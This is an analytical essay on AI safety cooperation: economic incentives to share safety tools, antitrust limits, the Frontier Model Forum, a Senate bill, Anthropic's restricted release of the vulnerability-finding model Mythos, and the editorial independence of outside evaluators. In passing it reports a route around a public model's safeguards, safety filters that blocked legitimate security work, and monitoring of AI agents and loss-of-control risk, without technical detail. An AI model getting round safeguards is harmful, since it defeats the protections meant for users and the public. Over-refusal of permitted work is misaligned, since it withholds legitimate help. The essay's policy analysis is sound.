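A company can gain from making its rivals safer. A board could already cite the risk of new restrictions on every company's models as a reason to share. A poisoning linked to one chatbot might also make customers lose confidence in all chatbots. Because such accidents are rare, a careful company would struggle to prove to customers that its product was safer, so keeping its safety research secret would win it little business.

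The owners of American nuclear power stations acted on this reasoning after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and circulate reports of faults. But most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so one company could help another without losing customers to it.

Direct competition between AI companies makes the calculation harder. Suppose each of five companies owns a different safety tool. Sharing one tool costs its owner $11 million, as in the earlier example of the poison filter, and lowers the chance of a serious accident among the five by one percentage point. An accident at any of them would cost every company $500 million. Sharing one tool therefore saves each company $5 million on average, so a company that shares alone loses $6 million. If all five share, each gives up $11 million and saves $25 million,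 so each gains $14 million.

Each company would do even better by taking the other four tools and withholding its own, which would save it $20 million at no cost. The group therefore needs a rule that only contributors receive the tools. Even then, its members would invest too little in safety, because the $500 million does not include harm to the public.

The argument also works better for disasters than for everyday failures. A bank will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, because insults would hurt its business. It has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. AI companies therefore have the strongest commercial reason to keep secret the tools that prevent ordinary failures, though many tools help with both.

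### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit group through which leading AI companies exchange safety information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all of them had signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

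- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats**, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The announcement restricted the exchange to members and to serious risks to national security and public safety. It mentioned ways models can fail or do harm, but no tools for preventing this. About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had also exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" and collections of jailbreaks. The group had used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, and it planned to share some tools that were too sensitive to publish.

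Outsiders cannot judge how well this works. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of the arrangement were public. The Forum has not said how often each member contributes, whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everything, or whether members have exchanged working filters.

The Forum's membership is also limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that it does not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-ups. A closed group can exchange jailbreaks that would be dangerous to publish, but it may exclude the companies that most need help. The Forum says it plans to try exchanges with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

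Members also cooperate directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared the effort to safety cooperation between airlines and said the three companies did not need an exemption from antitrust law. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, does not specify what the companies were exchanging, and the other two did not immediately comment.

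### Where antitrust law draws the line

Other people in the industry are less confident about the law. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said they had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns.

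In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court first asks whether there was an agreement. Anthropic needed no rival's consent to publish Petri, so its decision was not an agreement between competitors. A company that decides on its own to give away a tool therefore faces little risk under section 1.

If competitors did agree on something, the court decides how closely to examine the agreement. It treats some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, meaning it condemns them without weighing their benefits. It judges most others under the rule of reason, which compares their harms and benefits to competition. Joint research that produced a better filter could pass that test because customers would get a better product.

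Safety alone is a weak defence to an antitrust claim, however. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden engineers to compete on price for contracts, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was bad for public safety. AI companies that agreed to stop competing could not defend the agreement just by arguing that slower development would be safer. If the companies lost in court, private plaintiffs could recover three times their damages.

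The content of an agreement therefore matters more than whether its title mentions safety:

| What rival companies agree to do | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks or the code of a filter | Rule of reason, and usually lawful |
| Adopt a common safety test | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test shuts out smaller rivals |
| Tell each other their costs or launch plans | Risky, because it can help them coordinate prices or output |
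| Charge the same price for a safety filter | Illegal per se |
| Release no new model before a certain date | A limit on output, and possibly illegal per se |

The American antitrust agencies made a similar distinction in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends as a model for AI. They considered exchanging technical information about threats very unlikely to reduce competition, and contrasted it with exchanging prices, output or business plans. Both kinds of information can come up in the same meeting. For example, engineers discussing when to install a shared filter may reveal when their next model will launch, so companies need an agenda and a rule about which topics are off limits.

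Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a joint pause in development one of the hardest cases. It might be the most useful safety measure available, but courts could easily see it as a limit on output. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies can limit their exposure to actual rather than triple damages. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, and Just Security adds that its notification process rarely suits quick, informal exchanges between researchers.

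### The carmakers and pollution controls

Companies can use joint safety work to hold a technology back. For example, in January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars.

In 1955 the companies had agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties, which resembled the sharing that advocates want. But according to the department, they had also agreed that none would publicise or install a device before the others, and that they would jointly assess patents offered by outside inventors.

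The complaint described several delays. The companies allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install a simple valve on cars sold outside California. The valve returned leaking fumes to the engine to be burned. In 1964 the companies told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which allowed it to require controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then said they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

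Carmakers had an obvious motive to delay pollution controls, which made a car more expensive while most of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. The first company to install them would also prove to legislators that the technology worked, and legislators could then require it in every car. A promise that nobody would go first removed this threat. Since each company could use the others' patents for free, an inventor would gain no lead over its competitors.

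The companies settled in 1969 without admitting guilt, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They agreed not to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls, and to license the patents covered by their agreement without royalties to anyone who asked.

The European Commission reached a firmer conclusion in 2021 about a similar arrangement between Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen. The companies had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. All three admitted taking part. BMW and Volkswagen paid about €875 million in fines, while Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also said some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid.

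An AI company can have a legitimate interest in a shared start date. If every company had agreed to introduce a text watermark by a certain date, the agreement could have reduced the commercial risk that OpenAI found in its 2023 survey, though a court might still have asked whether it deprived customers of a product they preferred. Agreeing not to introduce a watermark before that date would have repeated what the carmakers allegedly did. European law later set a common deadline without requiring an agreement between the companies.

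### The Banks-Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. The bill lists six kinds of risk: theft or misuse of AI by certain foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, dangerous self-improvement by AI, and unauthorised access that could lead to such harm or serve those adversaries.

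The bill has two main parts. The first would let companies exchange information about these risks and help each other address them. That help could include software, data and staff, so one company could give another a working filter and lend engineers to install it. The second would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

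A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. A company receiving a tool would have to use it for security and maintain controls against other uses. The provision on exchange would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or sharing information about prices and costs. The government could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

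The exemption would cover only some safety tools, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making biological weapons. It would not cover a text watermark used to catch cheating students. A filter for ordinary poison recipes might qualify only if the recipes amounted to help with a chemical weapon. Companies could still exchange other tools under existing law, without the extra protection.

Supporters of the bill argue that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation even where the law would allow it. A Just Security article by people who contributed to the bill through the Law Reform Institute says that cautious company lawyers discourage researchers from contacting their counterparts at other companies. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and a company that asks for an opinion on a specific plan may wait months. New guidelines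 would help, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. Congress passed a similar exemption for cybersecurity information in 2015. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary, lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption answer that courts can already distinguish technical cooperation from a cartel. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most resisted a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can amend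 a statute. OpenAI's statement that it needs no exemption also weakens the case for one, at least for the matters it was discussing with Anthropic and Google.

The experts' objections are stronger against joint delays than against exchanges of tools. Companies that exchange a filter can usually still compete on everything else, and much of this exchange is probably already lawful. A joint delay can raise prices or protect the leading companies from a newcomer. The bill would also keep companies' notices to the Justice Department confidential, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn of a delay in time to challenge it. With a similar exemption, carmakers in the 1960s could have described their delays as time for further safety testing. They would have had to prove that this was their real purpose only after someone had discovered the arrangement and sued. Congress could reduce this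 risk by passing only the part on exchange, or by requiring public notice and a time limit for delays.

The bill has not become law. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal was now part of the annual defence bill, citing a person familiar with the matter. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Congress was still considering the defence bill in early December 2026, so it was uncertain whether the final version would include the exemption.

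Even if the exemption passed, it would allow companies to share but not require them to. The Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. A company that keeps a filter private because the filter attracts customers would still have that reason after the bill became law.

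## Anthropic's restricted release of a model that finds software flaws

A company may also withhold a tool because criminals could use it. Anthropic gave this reason on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do harm, such as stealing data or taking control of a machine. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

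Mythos is a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated safety tool, and Anthropic attributes the model's ability to find software flaws to its programming ability. This ability is dual-use because defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw. But a company can sincerely fear misuse and still profit from restricting access, so it matters who gets access and on what terms.

### The terms of the first release

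Anthropic chose the participants. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, nine technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could scan their own programs and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

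Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Split equally among 50 organisations, the credits would be worth up to $2 million each, though supplying them probably cost Anthropic less than the list price. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

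Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

### Wider access and government restrictions

Anthropic soon wanted to admit about 70 more companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the Trump administration objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That answer matters because a shortage would have been a reason to limit access unrelated to misuse or profit.

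On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Existing participants could upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those it employed. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely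 because the order was hard to comply with.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

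In October Anthropic replaced its case-by-case invitations with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations with evidence of relevant experience | Two weeks |
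| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

The existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. This is staged access, in which a company starts with a few users and admits more as it learns how to control the risk.

Anthropic released the newest version, Mythos 5.2, in November and still offers it only to vetted users. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says this version is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. So the public can now use the model, but only vetted users can use it without the usual safeguards.

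OpenAI had a similar model within about a month of the Glasswing announcement. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Mythos, although one major test put Mythos narrowly ahead. OpenAI also gave its model only to vetted defenders, so criminals could not simply switch supplier. In Anthropic's own November comparison, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one security test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two scores came from different tasks, so the gap does not reliably measure Anthropic's lead.

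### Flaws found, confirmed and repaired

Anthropic's progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Outsiders cannot check that total, because the partners counted flaws in their own software and mostly kept the details private. Anthropic explained that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw so that users can install a repair first. Some partners did give figures; Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

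The record for open-source software is more detailed. Anthropic scans projects with Mythos and other Claude models, and pays outside security firms to check some of the results. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard, which showed these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Findings | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Possible flaws that a Claude model flagged |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms had checked |
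| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the people who maintain the software, including 3,225 without outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a repair |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious ones first. The "confirmed" category includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The number of repairs is a better measure of safety, but it is imperfect because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and users may be slow to install the new version.

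Around the start of September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that the dashboard counted 421 repairs while the ledger listed 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The headline counts of serious flaws therefore probably overstate the danger, at least where they rely on Claude's ratings.

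Repairs are also slow. The dashboard's count of repaired flaws rose from 421 to 629 in about two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to repair the other 4,458 flaws reported by November, even if nobody found any more. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October, when it launched another programme for defenders, that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

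### The case for a head start

The argument for restricting Mythos is that an attack can take less time than a repair. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, test it and get users to install it. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a publicly known Windows flaw into a working attack, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos had found. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have exploited flaws before defenders repaired them.

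Starting with large software companies also makes sense on this view, because one repair by Microsoft, Apple or Google can protect millions of customers. A small hospital that never hears of Project Glasswing probably still uses software from one of these companies, and it could not repair that software itself even if it had Mythos.

This is a strong argument for a short restriction, as long as defenders use the time. It weakens as other companies build similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That forecast is also a reason to give defenders access quickly.

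### Objections and replies

Ten days after the launch, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie responded with *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They accept that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly and that giving large vendors early access is sensible. But they object that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems to defend first, while the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say.

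Schneier and Lie also doubt that 50 companies have the right expertise. Mythos probably works best on widely used software, because its training data contain so much of it. It may do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, unless an expert guides it. An attacker who knows those systems well could find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Schneier and Lie therefore call for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits, and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, including false alarms.

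Anthropic has met part of this objection. It began publishing confirmation rates in May, added healthcare and power organisations in June, and now accepts applications from individual researchers. But it still chooses what to publish and whom to admit. Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was still asking people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His denial goes too far if applied to April, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. OpenAI soon came close, though, and the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering it, but Aisle's work suggests that withholding Mythos kept less from attackers than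 the announcement implied.

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy research institute, is more concerned about concentrated power. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first such model, but argues that repeated restrictions would make the public dependent on a few companies and American agencies and distract from the slower work of repairing software. It notes that the administration proposed cutting the main civilian cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million. The repair figures support its emphasis on repair, because finding flaws is no longer what holds defenders back.

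Governments abroad have another reason to worry, since the June order showed that Washington could cut off their access overnight. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting publicly downloadable models without offering a supervised alternative may push users towards suppliers that nobody oversees, and would hurt poorer countries most. Anthropic's application process is such an alternative, provided that people in those countries can qualify and pay.

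Selective access also affects competition between the companies that receive it and those that do not. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos months before smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. Anthropic says that far more defenders should have such tools. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them, and that it was working on safeguards to make wider access possible.

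### Tests for a misuse reason

Outsiders cannot observe Anthropic's motives, and its directors may lawfully consider both safety and profit. These reasons lead to different restrictions, however. Fear of misuse justifies withholding the dangerous part of a tool from people who might do harm with it, for as long as the danger lasts, but a broader or longer restriction needs another justification.

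If Anthropic restricts the model to prevent misuse, access should depend on need and trustworthiness rather than ability to pay. Much of Anthropic's record fits this. It admitted Google, a direct competitor, and gave participants credits. It also charged the same for the restricted Mythos 5 as for the public Fable 5, according to Business Today (2026). The price has fallen since. Suppose a small maker of medical devices needs 200 million tokens of input and 10 million of output to check its code. That would have cost $6,250 at the Preview price, and costs $2,000 with Mythos 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The device maker can afford that, but a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to.

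Anthropic has offered volunteers some help. In August it announced a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and in October it began offering open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot tell whether equally important organisations with less money were left waiting.

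A company worried about misuse should also share any part of the tool that is much less dangerous than the whole. Anthropic accepts this principle. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting people instruct the model directly, and that a customer who receives only a suggested repair is much less able to misuse the model. From August 21, business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their own code but could not give it other instructions.

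Anthropic does best on this test, but it acted late. The scanning service existed in May with a weaker model, and customers waited three more months for Mythos. Building safeguards may explain some of the delay, and the June export controls probably added to it. But limiting the August service to customers on its Enterprise plan was a commercial choice, because paying for that plan does not make a customer less likely to misuse the model. The free scans for open-source projects, which began in October, partly corrected this.

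Anthropic does less well on whether the restriction has an end. It said from the start that wider release depended on better safeguards, but it set no date, and it decides when the safeguards are good enough. On June 2 it wrote that no AI developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. Seven days later it released Fable 5, with filters so cautious that they also blocked some legitimate security work. The public got the model quickly, but eight months after the launch the model's full security abilities are still restricted, and each new Mythos model has also started under restriction.

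A fixed date for lifting the restrictions would be risky, since nobody knows when safeguards will be good enough. But withholding a model protects nobody once criminals can freely use an equally capable one. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that downloadable models trail the best ones by six to nine months, which means an equivalent of Mythos Preview would be available to download between October 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic could promise to lift the restrictions on each model when outside testers find that a freely available one matches it. If misuse were the only reason for the restrictions, Anthropic would lose little by making that promise.

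Anthropic does worst on outside review of refusals. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days, but the published rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. The rules also let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government helps review applications for the highest level, which provides some outside check, but the government is not neutral. It opposed wider access in April and was fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of its models.

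An independent panel could read a sample of rejected applications in confidence and publish how many Anthropic rejected, why, and what kinds of applicants they came from. It could also hear appeals from hospitals or researchers who thought the company had misjudged them. The panel would not need access to Mythos or to details of any unpatched flaw, so the risk of misuse is not a reason to oppose creating one.

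## What outside evaluators of AI companies may publish

AI companies already let some outside evaluators see internal information in confidence to assess risk, and the evaluators then publish what the company permits. In principle, this gives the public an expert opinion without revealing anything useful to rivals. But readers have to be able to trust that opinion, so an evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access to information.

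### Talks over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because the findings might reveal trade secrets.

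The companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and might later take what they learned to a rival. One of the two people described two safeguards under discussion. Company staff would watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

Both safeguards could make the evaluations worse. Researchers may be less frank about their employer's failures while a colleague listens. Evaluators confined to one company also cannot compare it with others. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, made such a comparison in 2026. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote a private report for each company, and let each approve which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version. Rather than work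 with only one company, an evaluator could assign separate teams to competing companies, as law firms and auditors do.

According to sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that firms new to the work need its approval for their reports until they understand its models. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts were large.

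Two unnamed people are thin evidence for what happened in private talks. METR's publications, however, show that Anthropic had considerable formal power over texts by an evaluator it knew well:

| Work by METR | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened or what METR may say |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Review and edit | METR approved the edited version |
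| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 20 | Veto or redact | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions |
| Assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, November 5 | Redact any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it |
| Reports by the embedded team, under terms announced on October 15 | Redact within categories set in advance, but not veto | METR may say whether it considers the redactions justified |

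METR (2026) disclosed the September terms at the top of its summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them before announcing its new terms, and that they expected different terms in future.

A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest and unaltered. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of a company, seven favourable and three critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. Of the eight reviews the public sees, 88% are favourable, compared with 70% of all ten. If the company redacts a review instead, readers can at least see that something is missing.

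The October 15 terms are an improvement. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six people received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can demand redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

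Payment can also influence a report. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator depends more on a client that both pays it and must approve its reports, which is a reason to end the approval right for new firms quickly.

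### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of November 5 is the best example so far of a public conclusion that rests largely on secret evidence. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

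Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the supporting figures. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

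METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

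Readers can still work out which conclusions depend most on the missing evidence. The benchmark analysis gives 1.9, close to METR's overall judgment of two, so the secret evidence does not seem to have changed the central estimate much. The 80% figure is harder to assess and is best read as an informed guess, because benchmark scores cannot show what caused an improvement and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher said that AI let people try experiments they used to skip, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

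METR's conduct offers some further reassurance. It reported that its team was not unanimous, and that one member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, after which a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It had also criticised Anthropic before, writing in May that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator who read the same material might disagree. Showing the evidence to a second evaluator would be a better check than asking readers to trust METR more.

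Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This defence is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrecy, because anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly has reason not to help slower companies catch up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so readers can't tell from them which reason mattered more.

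The defence is stronger for some information than for the rest. A description of a new training method would help a rival directly. But Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Rivals could learn something about Anthropic's priorities from a rough percentage, but little about how to train a better model. Anthropic could also let redactions expire, since a research estimate that would help competitors in November 2026 will probably be much less useful to them a year later.

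#### The public and private versions of one estimate

A company can leave out important information without redacting anything. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read put the central estimate just below two. It said that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

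The public sentence was defensible but conveyed more certainty than the company had. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public would not have learned of the difference without someone who could compare the two versions.

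A company can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting it, which is even harder for readers to notice. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions that the company wanted comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. A rule about redactions does not cover evidence omitted this way.

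#### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who has co-written a METR investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra's reason is that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult scientific judgments that other scientists should be able to make for themselves. Publication would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators.

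Another of Cotra's reasons is that competitors find it socially and legally hard to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public. A detailed public account of how one company monitors its AI agents could let another build the same protection, which it could not do from a verdict that the monitoring is adequate.

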